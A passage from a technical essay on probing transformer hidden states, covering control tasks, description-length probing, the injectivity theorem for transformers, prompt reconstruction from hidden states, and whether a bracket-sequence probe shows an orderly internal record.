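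*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) uses conditional usable information, which measures what a vector adds to something already known. Applied to the brackets, this measure gives at least 3.40 usable bits beyond the count. That figure is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that the hidden state holds only the count.

It is better to estimate usable information from the probe's probabilities than from its accuracy. Xu and colleagues prove that estimates from a sample are reliable as long as the family of predictors isn't too complex. The two measures can also disagree badly. In *Cosine Misleads* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, one probe picked the right answer letter 66% of the time, against 25% by chance. But its average loss was 1.307, worse than the 1.267 from predicting the overall frequency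 of each letter, so by that measure the probe established no usable information.

### Control tasks

Usable information depends on the family of predictors, and the definition doesn't specify which family to use. A flexible enough probe can compute the answer itself from raw information in the vector. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to detect this.

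Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45, and the word kept that tag wherever it appeared. "Dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can learn such tags only by memorising them word by word. They defined

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

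| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP could learn random labels nearly as well as real ones. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that probes use it as a shortcut.

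Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to choose probes for selectivity. The ideal solution to a control task is a lookup table, so selecting this way favours probes that are bad at memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a different problem when its method, which other tests had suggested was highly selective, scored 74% on random tags. It suggests that a random task may still depend on information in the vector, in this case the identity of the word, so the control score is not due to the probe alone.

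Researchers who use selectivity and those who use the gain over a control function may disagree less than they seem to. As *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) recounts, Zhu and Rudzicz showed in 2020 that a probe's average loss equals the entropy of the labels, minus the information the vector carries about them, plus the probe's own error. Expressed in terms of this loss, the two measures have closely related errors, and under idealised conditions they are equivalent.

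Researchers still use selectivity. *Understanding AI from the Inside* teaches it as the standard check, and *Where meaning lives* (2026) uses it as the main outcome in studying where models store aspects of word meaning. Others have adapted the control to their data. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will work. Patching works more often with states from early positions, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. To account for this, the control shuffles labels only among hidden states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat it.

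*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that control tasks don't apply to its probes, which read the number of characters in a word, because a word's identity doesn't reveal its spelling. This isn't persuasive. Each word has a fixed number of characters, so a probe can memorise the number for each word in its training data. The argument works only for words that the probe has never seen.

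The bracket probe has the same weakness. It has a different label for each of the 35 prefixes. A control task in the style of Hewitt and Liang would give each prefix a random label, and if no two prefixes shared one, this would only rename the labels. The probe would be equally accurate on both tasks, so its selectivity, the difference between the two accuracies, would be zero whether the hidden state held an orderly list of brackets or 35 unrelated vectors.

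*Refit the Probe* (2026) tests balanced brackets and other small tasks with a different control that shuffles whole sequences of labels between inputs. The real bracket probes scored 100%, while the controls scored 24%, the accuracy possible from position alone. This control guards against flaws in the procedure, such as test answers leaking into training. But the shuffled labels have no connection to the hidden states, so even a probe with unlimited capacity to memorise classes would fail on new sequences.

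### Description length

The effort a probe needs is another way to tell a real pattern from a memorised one. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine that Alice has the vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. They measure how many bits Alice must send for Bob to learn all the labels.

In the version that is easier to use, called online coding, Alice sends the first $t_1$ labels without any compression, at $\log_2 K$ bits each for $K$ possible labels. Both then train the same probe on these examples, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next block. They retrain on everything sent so far and carry on until they reach the end. The total is

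$$L = t_1\log_2 K + \sum_{j=t_1+1}^{n}\log_2\frac{1}{q_j}$$

where $n$ is the number of examples and $q_j$ is the probability that the most recently trained probe gives to the correct label of example $j$. A probe that learns quickly gives a short code, while one that reaches the same final accuracy only after many examples gives a long one. In the other version, variational coding, Alice also pays for sending the probe's weights, so a complicated probe costs more.

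Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a larger MLP probe. On ELMo's word vectors, which contain no context yet, accuracy was higher for random tags (96.3%) than for real parts of speech (93.7%). But the description length, measured with the online code, was 302 kilobits for the random tags and 173 for the real ones. On the next layer up, it was 515 and 96 kilobits. Across ten probe designs for the word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, while description length was shorter for the real ones in all ten. Variational coding also removes units that a probe doesn't need. On the word vectors, it left the two hidden layers with 33 and 49 units for parts of speech, and 214 and 137 for random tags.

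The bracket probe's description length would be more informative than its final accuracy because it would show how many examples the probe needed. But it can't fix the problem with the labels, since renaming the 35 prefixes leaves both description length and accuracy unchanged.

### Withholding some of the prefixes

Yan and colleagues validated their probe on sequences with planted brackets randomly arranged among background tokens. They don't mention holding out any prefixes from the probe's training data. A probe tested this way can succeed by classifying each hidden state as one of 35 cases it was trained on. Its success shows that these cases have different hidden states, and the information bounds above still hold, but it doesn't show that anyone could decode a history absent from the training data.

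A probe that chooses among whole prefixes won't work for that harder test, because it has no training examples of the missing label. The test needs a separate read-out for each bracket. At length 7, the first bracket always opens, so six read-outs are enough, each predicting whether one of the remaining brackets opened. The experimenter could train them on 28 of the 35 prefixes and test them on the other seven, then rotate until every prefix had been left out once. A prefix would count as decoded only if all six answers were right.

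Success on the 28 training prefixes would prove very little, because in 128 dimensions a linear probe can usually split 28 tight clusters into any two groups, even random ones. A probe can succeed on the seven prefixes left out of training only if the fourth bracket shifts the hidden state in much the same direction whatever the other brackets are. The rules make some answers easy to guess, so the same probes should also be run on just the count and the last three brackets, to show how accurate they can be with only a short summary.

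*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) used probes to predict statistics of short word sequences, with no sequence appearing in both the training and test data. The control probe therefore couldn't succeed by memorizing sequences, and its $R^2$ was always negative. Selectivity is the real probe's score minus the control's, so a negative control score makes selectivity higher than the real score. With this design, it is better to report the two scores separately.

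The design could also help show whether the bracket model stores a list of past brackets or a probability distribution over the strings it might be processing. Suppose the hidden state is an average of unrelated vectors, one for each string that is still possible. No string can begin with two different prefixes of the same length, so read-outs trained on some prefixes would not generalize to the missing ones. They would generalize if the hidden state were a list with a consistent direction for each bracket. The difference would be smaller if the model's string vectors reflected the order of the brackets.

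A stricter version would also remove from the transformer's training data every string that begins with a withheld prefix. If the probe still succeeded, that would show that the model records histories absent from both its own training data and the probe's.

### When a probe fails

A probe's failure on the withheld prefixes would not show that the hidden state lacks them. Fano's inequality turns high accuracy into a lower bound on information, but low accuracy gives no upper bound, because a better decoder might exist. *Excess Separability* (2026) calls a negative result weak evidence of absence. Such a result shows only that a linear probe could not find the property at the layer and position tested.

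Pimentel and colleagues' results include failures of this kind. In Basque, their probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech when given BERT's vectors, but only 0.29 when given fastText's. If BERT's vectors identify the word, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, they contain all the information in fastText's and can't leave more uncertainty about the part of speech. The BERT probes therefore failed to extract information that was there, even though they were deep networks and the best of 50 attempts.

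Trying several kinds of probe with more training data makes a negative result more convincing, but it can't rule out every possible decoder. *Intelligence, physics and information* describes a case in which any reasonable neural network would end up as a useless classifier even though the data could contain a full bit of information about the answer.

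## Would almost any transformer pass the test?

A failed probe can't show that a hidden state lacks the history, and a transformer's hidden state almost certainly contains it. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2026) that a transformer almost surely gives different hidden states to different inputs, as Pimentel and colleagues had assumed. The result holds for random weights as well as trained ones, so the bracket model very probably had a different hidden state for each of the 35 bracket prefixes even before training.

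The bracket probe adds evidence of how far apart the hidden states are and how easily a simple decoder can distinguish them.

### Why collisions are so unlikely

A simple model can turn three coin tosses into one number by giving each toss a weight and adding up the weights of the tosses that landed heads. Two different records give the same number only if the weights satisfy a particular equation, such as $w_1 = w_2$ for heads-tails-tails and tails-heads-tails, or $w_1 + w_2 = w_3$ for heads-heads-tails and tails-tails-heads. Each equation describes a plane in the three-dimensional space of weights, and a plane has no volume. Weights drawn at random from a continuous range therefore have zero probability of landing on any of these planes, so the number identifies the full record without any training.

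The differences can be extremely small, however. With 100 tosses and weights between 0 and 1, all $2^{100}$ records fall between 0 and 100, so at least two lie within $10^{-28}$ of each other.

The theorem extends this argument to transformers. Suppose someone draws a model's weights from a distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian, and trains it for $T$ steps of gradient descent with step sizes between 0 and 1. Let $r(s;\theta_T)$ be the final-layer hidden state at the last position of input $s$, given the resulting weights $\theta_T$. With probability one,

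$$s \neq s' \implies r(s;\theta_T) \neq r(s';\theta_T)$$

for all inputs up to the model's maximum length. The proof starts with one pair of inputs and the squared distance between their hidden states, as a function of the weights:

$$g(\theta) = \lVert r(s;\theta) - r(s';\theta)\rVert^2$$

The two inputs collide, meaning they get the same hidden state, exactly where $g$ is zero. A transformer computes its hidden states with sums, products, exponentials, divisions and smooth activation functions. These are all real-analytic, meaning that a convergent power series describes them around any point. So $g$ is real-analytic too, and a real-analytic function that is zero throughout a region with nonzero volume is zero everywhere. Therefore, either the two inputs collide for every choice of weights, or the set of weights that makes them collide has zero volume.

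We can rule out the first possibility by finding one choice of weights that separates the pair. If the inputs differ in their last token or in length, we can switch off everything except the starting vectors for token and position, and choose vectors that differ. If the inputs differ only at earlier positions, we can set one attention head so that the last position attends almost entirely to the first mismatch and copies the token there. Since there are finitely many pairs of inputs, the collision sets for all pairs together still have no volume, so random weights miss them.

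Training could undo this only by squashing a region of possible weights onto the collision set. A gradient step moves the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta)$, where $L$ is the loss and $\eta$ the step size. The determinant of this step's derivative determines how much the step stretches or shrinks a small region. This determinant is another real-analytic function, and Nikolaou and colleagues find a point where it isn't zero, so it is zero only on a set without volume. Everywhere else, the step is locally reversible and can't squash a region onto such a set. The weights therefore still have a density after each step and still miss the collision set. The same argument works for training on random batches of data.

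The proof does not depend on what the model learns. Even a model trained only to compute the lead of heads over tails will almost surely never give two different records exactly the same hidden state.

### What the theorem assumes

The proof requires smooth activation functions, such as GELU, so it doesn't cover ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero and has a corner there. The training result covers plain gradient descent, and *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) extends it to every layer and to smooth optimizers such as Adam. But the proof doesn't cover gradient clipping or low-precision training, and developers of large models commonly use both. It is hard to see why either would push the weights onto the collision set in particular, but the proof doesn't rule it out.

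Someone could also build collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same starting vector, but it is practically impossible for random initialisation to produce one.

A more serious exception arises in the many current models, including Llama, that represent position by adjusting the queries and keys according to the distance between tokens, rather than by adding a vector for each position. If such a model reads either a single token or the same token twice, without a marker for the start of the text, all the values in the attention average are identical. The final hidden state is therefore the same in both cases, whatever the weights. A start marker normally prevents this, because its share of the average changes with the length of the text. Von Strauss's theorem allows for such exceptions by stating that either some pair of inputs has the same final hidden state for every choice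 of weights, or almost every choice gives all inputs different final hidden states.

Finally, the theorem is about real numbers, while computers store a limited number of digits, a caveat that *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) repeats when it builds on the result. This matters for long inputs. A hidden state in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each it can take at most $2^{65,536}$ values. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so beyond roughly 3,900 tokens there are more possible inputs than possible hidden states, and some inputs must share a hidden state. The model accepts inputs more than thirty times that long. Nearly all of these possible inputs would be gibberish, and nobody is likely to come across two that share a hidden state by chance.

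The bracket prefix is far below this limit. Identifying one of the 16,796 strings takes 14 bits, and the bracket model's hidden state has 128 numbers to store those bits.

### Looking for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues also looked for collisions in existing language models. They sampled 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, web pages and computer code, and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about 5 billion in total. They found no collisions at any layer. The closest pairs they inspected in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B were pieces of Python code that differed only in blank lines at the end.

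In a second, more exhaustive test, they took the ten prompts with the most similar hidden states, added every token in the vocabulary to each, and compared the results. They report more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. This is ten times the 34 billion pairs of tokens in the vocabulary of Gemma 3 1B, one of the two models tested, so each comparison must have been between two continuations of the same prompt, which differ only in their last token. Since a hidden state starts out as the vector for the current token, a model with no memory of earlier tokens would pass this test too.

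The most relevant experiment for memory is a smaller one. They took 10,000 different passages of 50 tokens from Wikipedia and ended each with the words "Complete this: The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The models predicted "dog" every time, but the last-token states all differed. The smallest distances between any two of them were:

| Layer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
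| First | 0.012 | 0.046 | 0.087 |
| Middle | 0.265 | 0.733 | 2.302 |
| Last | 3.494 | 6.227 | 18.913 |

The distances increase from layer to layer, but the hidden-state vectors also get longer with depth. When von Strauss divided such distances by the vectors' average length on other prompts, the ratios stayed roughly level across layers.

These hidden states retain information about the text that doesn't affect the most likely next word, but good prediction may still require it. The text after "dog" may well depend on the passage at the start, and the exact probability of "dog" may depend on it slightly too. The passages would then belong to different predictive states, and even a perfectly compressed summary would distinguish them. The bracket task allows a cleaner test because we can calculate which histories have the same future.

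The absence of collisions is also weak evidence of how much a hidden state retains. If each of the 100,000 prompts had a random 64-bit label, the chance that any two labels matched would be less than one in a billion. Yet 64 bits cannot store even four tokens from Llama's vocabulary. The tests are consistent with the theorem, but a short fingerprint of each prompt would also have passed them.

### Recovering the prompt

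Recovering the text is a more demanding test than finding no collisions, and Nikolaou and colleagues developed an algorithm, SipIt, to do it. SipIt requires the model's weights and the hidden states at every position in one layer. The first hidden state depends only on the first token, so SipIt tries candidate tokens until one produces a matching state. It then fixes that token and finds the second the same way, and so on to the end. To save time, it uses gradients to find a vector that would produce the right hidden state, and tries tokens with similar vectors first.

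SipIt recovered all 100 prompts exactly from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and ten were random sequences. SipIt averaged 28 seconds per prompt, while trying tokens in random order took more than an hour.

This result is important for privacy because anyone who obtains a model's stored hidden states can reconstruct what the user typed. It is not evidence that a single hidden state retains the earlier tokens. At each step, SipIt already has those tokens and only has to identify the current one. It would work just as well if each hidden state encoded only its own token.

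The theorem implies that the last hidden state alone is enough in principle to recover the prompt, but SipIt needs the hidden states at every position. With all of them, it needs at most about a million attempts to recover 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of roughly 50,000. With only the last one, it couldn't confirm one token at a time, and an exhaustive search would cover about $10^{94}$ prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues leave an efficient method for this case to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) mistakenly describes SipIt as recovering a prompt from a single hidden state. A test of memory has to start from one hidden state, as the bracket probe does.

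How much information can be recovered depends on the method, even when the information is certainly there. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) tested a different search on GPT-2. This search chooses a token only after it has finished adjusting the vector. It recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts, and 97.5% with twice as many steps and five times as many candidate tokens. SipIt recovered 100% of the prompts in their comparison. Most of the other search's failures involved common function words, whose vectors have many close neighbours.

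### When different is not different enough

*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* sketches an extension of the theorem from hidden states to a model's output, in which two different inputs almost surely lead to different next-token probabilities. In the earlier example of a coin that lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time, the correct probability of another head is 0.7 when heads are two ahead. A transformer that had learned this almost perfectly might give 0.70001 after one record with that lead and 0.70002 after another. By the theorem's standard, its prediction would contain the whole record of tosses. But the slightest noise would erase such a small difference, so nobody would call it a memory of the tosses.

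A more useful measure is the margin, the distance between the hidden states of two inputs. Let $m$ be the smallest margin in a set of inputs. Von Strauss proves that if each state moves by less than $m/2$, no two of them can meet. If they move by $m/2$ or more, the two closest states could meet at the point halfway between them.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) show how small margins can get in *Transformers need glasses!*. They compare a sequence with a copy that repeats the last token once, and prove that the final hidden states get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows, assuming that the effect of position fades with distance. They call this representational collapse.

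A simple average shows why this happens. Suppose attention is spread evenly, and compare $n-1$ zeros followed by a single 1 with the same zeros followed by two 1s. The averages are

$$\frac{1}{n} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{2}{n+1}$$

The two averages differ by about 0.08 for $n = 10$ and by about 0.001 for $n = 1{,}000$. In a transformer, each layer also adds the average to the current vector, but both sequences end in the same token, so this doesn't help separate them. The feed-forward network then receives nearly identical vectors and returns nearly identical results.

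This doesn't contradict the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues, because the two averages differ for every $n$ above 1. But no fixed minimum distance separates them at all lengths, and in practice the difference can become tiny even in short strings. When Barbero and colleagues asked Gemma 7B to count the ones in a string, adding one more 1 to about 50 of them changed the final hidden state by little more than rounding error. In a related copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the hidden states well apart. The problem also caused copying errors. Gemini 1.5 began to get the final 0 of a string wrong when about 300 ones came before it.

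Planted brackets should be less vulnerable to this. A full string of 20 brackets spans about 80 tokens on average, and the random tokens between them break up long repetitions. But each bracket still has to leave a large enough trace among dozens of other tokens.

Training can also weaken the trace each token leaves. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) studied why large models direct much of their attention to the start marker, which carries little information. In a typical prompt, the largest Llama 3.1 model directed almost 80% of its attention there. When they removed the marker from Gemma 7B's input, replacing a single word disturbed the hidden states of other tokens much more. They argue that attending to the marker keeps the hidden states at different positions from blending together. It also means that each hidden state takes in less of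 the text before it.

### Rounding the weights and rounding the states

Von Strauss measured margins in Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, using up to 100,000 texts. He found no collisions at the models' normal precision or after rounding the hidden states to 8 bits per number. At 4 bits, he found 1,713 colliding pairs in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

The margin explains the difference. If the rounding step is $\delta$, each of the $d$ numbers in a hidden state moves by at most $\delta/2$, and the whole vector by at most $\sqrt{d}\,\delta/2$. Rounding is therefore guaranteed to be safe if this is less than half the margin:

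$$\delta < \frac{m}{\sqrt{d}}$$

For this model $\sqrt{d}$ is 64, so the step must be smaller than one sixty-fourth of the margin. The 8-bit steps were consistent with this condition, but the 4-bit steps broke it in the deeper layers. He also rounded crudely, using a single step size for each layer, set by the largest number in any of its hidden states. One extreme value therefore made the steps coarse for all the other values in the layer. A finer method might avoid some of the collisions.

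By contrast, Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in models with 4-bit precision. They rounded the weights, while von Strauss rounded the hidden states. Suppose a model multiplies its input by 0.7183. If we round this weight to 0.7, the outputs change, but the inputs 3.01 and 3.02 still give different outputs, 2.107 and 2.114. If we then round the outputs to whole numbers, both become 2. Similarly, rounding a transformer's weights produces a slightly different transformer that still computes its hidden states at higher precision, while rounding the hidden states merges any two that round to the same values.

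Rounding the weights increased the smallest distance between final-layer states by factors of about 1.5 to 5 in the three models tested. SipIt also recovered all 50 test prompts from the hidden states of 4-bit versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. The theorem doesn't strictly cover either case, because the distribution of rounded weights has no density. But only rounding the hidden states themselves directly erases differences between them.

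Random noise can hide a prompt too. Bell trained a decoder that recovered 94% of prefixes exactly from GPT-2's hidden states at all positions. After he added noise designed to conceal the input, the decoder recovered none.

Von Strauss also reports that separation in the worst cases declines as texts get longer, but this is weak evidence that changing one token matters less in a long text. The margins, relative to the norm of the hidden states, stayed fairly stable between 16 and 512 tokens. The measure that fell was the distance between two hidden states divided by the number of positions at which the texts differed. He calculated this for random pairs of texts, which differ at nearly every position. Doubling their length roughly doubles the number of differences, so the ratio would fall by about half even if the distance stayed the same. A direct test would change a single early token and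 measure how far the last hidden state moves.

### The untrained model as a baseline

If random weights already keep histories apart, a probe result is evidence of learning only if it beats the same probe on an untrained model. One of von Strauss's experiments suggests that this baseline could be strong. He trained a small GPT-2 from scratch and found that the distance between nearby texts, relative to the length of the hidden states, stayed close to its initial value of about 0.2 during training. By this measure, random weights separated texts about as well as trained ones did. He leaves a systematic comparison with untrained models to future work.

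The bracket probe's task is harder than telling texts apart. It has to give the same answer for all sequences with the same bracket prefix, even though their background tokens differ and so, almost surely, do their hidden states. On average, three of every four tokens are background, so the order of the brackets has to change the hidden state in ways the probe can distinguish from the variation those tokens cause. The theorem doesn't predict that a small probe could do this 98.6% of the time.

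A rough calculation suggests that an untrained model would do poorly on the test. Small random weights spread attention almost evenly, so the first layer adds roughly the average of the values so far. If we ignore rescaling, each value is the sum of a token part and a position part, and rearranging the earlier tokens doesn't change the average of either. The average therefore shows roughly how many brackets have opened and closed, but not their order.

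The hidden state depends on token order from the second layer onwards. The vectors at earlier positions are now averages over shorter prefixes, and the earliest tokens are included in more of those averages. This gives each bracket a slightly different weight depending on its position, much like the coin-toss model with random weights. But the weights also depend on where the brackets fall among the background tokens, and the probe isn't given those positions.

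So a probe on an untrained model might recover the open-bracket count fairly well but the order of the brackets poorly. Larger initial weights would make attention less even and could change this, so the experiment is worth running. A score far below 95% on the untrained model would mean that training made the order readable. If the score were nearly as high as on the trained model, the architecture would explain most of the probe's success, and there would be little reason to think the model had learned to keep a record.

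Some researchers already use an untrained model as a control. *Inside the Loop* (2026) trains transformers to follow a chain of steps through a permutation, and uses linear probes to look for the intermediate results in their hidden states. It compares these probes with probes trained on shuffled labels and with probes on an untrained model. The second comparison tests whether training made the intermediate results readable.

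Results also depend on which parts of the model stay untrained. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) searched for small subsets of a model's weights that predict the next token from the current one alone. In the billion-parameter language model Pythia 1B, it found such a subset even when all the layers were random, as long as the vectors for reading and predicting tokens came from the trained model. The subset's predictions had a correlation of 0.986 with the true frequencies of word pairs. When those vectors were random too, the search found no good match.

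The bracket model could have a similar shortcut. Training might give all the background tokens similar starting vectors and make the two brackets stand out. Even random layers would then pass on a much cleaner signal. Two baselines would separate these effects, one with every weight random and one with random layers but trained token vectors. Each should use several random seeds, with the same probe and amount of probe training data as the original experiment.

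The same baselines would be useful for the variance measurements. In the trained model, the bracket prefix left only 2 to 4% of the variance in hidden states unexplained. If those measurements included different background tokens, the trained model must have suppressed nearly all the variation from the background. Random weights don't systematically favor brackets over other tokens, so the background should account for a much larger share of the variance in an untrained model. A large gap between the two models would be evidence that training taught the model to keep information about the brackets and ignore the background.

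## What does a shared two-dimensional projection add?

Yan and colleagues' probe projects hidden states onto the same plane for every prefix length from 2 to 7. Because this works, they also conclude that the hidden state's information about the bracket prefix is "arranged along consistent directions" across different lengths and arrangements of the background tokens.

If the directions were strongly consistent, the hidden state would resemble a list with labelled slots, and a researcher could read or change the third bracket in the same way however many brackets followed it. The probe supports consistency across background tokens, since a single classifier at each length has to handle all of them. The evidence for consistency across lengths is much weaker, because one plane can work for all six lengths even if the hidden states for different prefixes have nothing in common.

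### Why one plane can serve every length

Hidden states with the same bracket prefix form a cluster, whose centre is their average. There are 35 centres at length 7 and 76 across all six lengths.

We can project these centres onto a line by taking the inner product of each one with a vector $u$. Two centres $c$ and $c'$ land on the same point only if

$$u \cdot (c - c') = 0$$

so $u$ has to be exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. As with the random weights for coin tosses, a randomly chosen $u$ has zero probability of meeting this condition for any of the 849 pairs of centres with the same prefix length. A random line therefore almost surely keeps all prefixes of the same length distinct, and so does a random plane.

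Training can also determine where the projection puts the centres. Each axis of the plane has 128 weights and a constant that the classifier can add, so there are 129 adjustable numbers. Sending 76 centres to chosen places along that axis imposes only 76 conditions. A solution exists whenever the centres are affinely independent, meaning that none lies in the flat space through the others, and 76 random points in 128 dimensions almost surely are. So we could give every prefix a random vector and still find one plane on which the 35 prefixes of length 7 form a neat grid and the 20 prefixes of length 6 form another.

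By the same reasoning, a flat boundary can split 35 affinely independent centres into any two groups, so linear separation of tight clusters is also weak evidence of an orderly layout.

### Distance compared with noise

Real clusters have some width, so distinct centres don't guarantee an accurate probe. Accuracy depends on the distance between centres relative to the spread within clusters. Projecting from 128 dimensions onto a random plane shrinks distances by a factor of about eight, and it shrinks the spread within clusters by about as much if that spread is equal in all directions. But the 35 clusters have much closer neighbours on the plane, relative to their width, than they did in 128 dimensions.

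A rough estimate shows how well a random plane might do. In the final layer, the bracket prefix left 4% of the variance in hidden states unexplained, averaged over lengths 7 to 18. Suppose that the same figure holds at length 7, that the clusters are equally wide in every direction and that their centres form a bell-shaped cloud. On a random plane, the variance between centres is then about 24 times the variance within clusters, and the best possible classifier is right about

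$$\frac{\ln(1+k)}{k} \approx 62\%, \qquad k = \frac{35}{24}$$

of the time. Always naming the likeliest prefix would be right 3.4% of the time, and the count with the last three brackets would allow 51%. A plane chosen without looking at the data might therefore beat a fairly detailed summary.

The trained plane reached 98.6%, so training it probably helped a lot. But the training could have helped by spacing the clusters more evenly and avoiding noisy directions, neither of which requires consistent directions for the brackets.

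Three baselines would show how much the shared plane adds:

- a random plane, with the MLPs trained as before
- the plane in which the hidden states vary most, which principal component analysis (PCA) finds without using the labels
- the full trained probe on artificial data, with the 76 centres replaced by random vectors of similar size and the real noise left around them

The artificial data would be the most informative. If the probe still scored above 95%, its success on the real hidden states would not be evidence of consistent directions. If it scored much lower, the real centres must have some regularity that the projection relies on. It isn't obvious which would happen, because forcing 76 unrelated centres into neat layouts can also magnify the noise.

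Researchers studying larger models already use such baselines. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, divided GPT-2's hidden states into subspaces and measured how strongly the effect of changing one piece of information, such as the previous token, was concentrated in a single subspace. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.21 for a random rotation and 0.32 and 0.38 for two versions of PCA.

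### What a separate classifier at each length allows

The bracket probe uses the same plane at every length, but a separate MLP reads the plane at each length. The layout can therefore change completely from one length to the next. For example, the prefix `(()((` could be in the top left corner at length 5 and its continuations at length 7 could be scattered along the bottom, because each MLP would learn the layout for its own length.

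The MLPs may not have been necessary. The squared distance from a hidden state $h$ to the centre $c_i$ is

$$\lVert h - c_i\rVert^2 = \lVert h\rVert^2 - 2\,c_i \cdot h + \lVert c_i\rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert h\rVert^2$ is the same for every centre, so the nearest centre is the one with the highest score $c_i \cdot h - \lVert c_i\rVert^2/2$. This score is a linear probe whose weights are the centres. It works in any number of dimensions, including two, if the clusters are tight enough.

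Yan and colleagues plot well-separated clusters at length 7, so the nearest-centre rule might have done nearly as well as the MLP. It would also have given them centres to compare across lengths, whereas little can be learned about the layout from an MLP's weights. If the MLP were much more accurate, that would suggest that some clusters are bent, stretched or much wider than others.

### Seven brackets on a line

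The first bracket always opens, so six brackets can vary at length 7. A plane has only two independent directions, so these six can't each have their own. They can still all be recoverable if they differ in scale.

In fact, a single number can store any sequence of brackets. Let $b$ be 1 for an opening bracket and 0 for a closing one. Start with $x = 0$ and, at each new bracket, update

$$x \leftarrow \frac{x}{3} + \frac{2b}{3}$$

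For `(()`, $x$ becomes 2/3, then 8/9, then 8/27. The latest bracket can be read from $x$, which is at least 2/3 after `(` and at most 1/3 after `)`. Since 8/27 is below 1/3, the third bracket is `)`. Undoing the update with $3x - 2b$ gives 8/9, so the second is `(`. Undoing it again gives 2/3, so the first is also `(`. As the sequences get longer, the possible values of $x$ trace out the Cantor set, the fractal that remains after repeatedly removing the middle third of every remaining line segment.

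After $l$ brackets, the number is

$$x = \sum_{j=1}^{l} \frac{2\,b_j}{3^{\,l-j+1}}$$

Suppose that two sequences of length $l$, read backwards from the latest bracket, first differ at the $k$th bracket. This difference changes $x$ by $2/3^k$, and older brackets can cancel at most $1/3^k - 1/3^l$ of that, so the two values of $x$ differ by at least $1/3^k + 1/3^l$. This is never less than $2/3^l$. At length 7, the smallest gap is about 0.0009. At length 18, it is about five billionths, which is too small for ordinary 32-bit numbers to preserve reliably.

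If the noise is below half the smallest gap, a nearest-centre rule would identify all 35 prefixes from this one number. But a linear read-out works well only for the latest bracket, because that is the leading digit, as in the binary fraction of coin tosses. A model could therefore pass the whole-prefix test even if a linear probe could not read each bracket in the prefix.

Variance would also be a poor guide to what such a code stores. If the brackets were independent and equally likely to open or close, the latest bracket would account for about 89% of the variance in $x$. The second bracket of seven would account for less than 0.002%, although it could still be recovered exactly from $x$.

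### A separate direction for each bracket

An additive code with separate directions comes closer to what "consistent directions" suggests:

$$h = h_0 + \sum_{j} b_j v_j$$

Here each bracket position $j$ has its own vector $v_j$, which the hidden state includes if that bracket opened. To read bracket $j$, we need a vector $u_j$ whose inner product with $v_j$ is 1 and with every other $v_i$ is 0. Such a vector exists for every bracket when no $v_j$ is a linear combination of the others.

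The Cantor-style code has the same additive form, but all its vectors lie on one line, so these separate read-outs don't exist. The vectors also change as the sequence grows, so the third bracket has a weight of 2/3 when it arrives and 2/243 after four more brackets. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) likewise treats linear storage and linear access as separate assumptions and finds a gap between what linear and nonlinear decoders can recover.

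Projecting onto a plane can hide the fact that each bracket has its own direction in the hidden state. If the hidden state had six separate directions, the probe could place brackets 2 to 4 on the horizontal axis with weights of 4, 2 and 1, and brackets 5 to 7 on the vertical axis with the same weights. Every prefix would then have its own square on an eight-by-eight board, and the probe would succeed without showing the six directions.

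### Layouts that networks learn

Networks sometimes store sequences by scale. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), a type of recurrent network, to repeat up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The researchers then edited the final hidden state and checked whether the network repeated the sequence with the intended change.

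One kind of edit assumed that each position had its own subspace, and another that each pair of neighbouring tokens did. A third assumed that each token had the same direction at every position, while its size depended on the position. They call this last layout an "onion", since the network has to peel off the largest token before it can read the next. The edits produced the right sequence this often:

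| Numbers in the hidden state | Subspace per position | Subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
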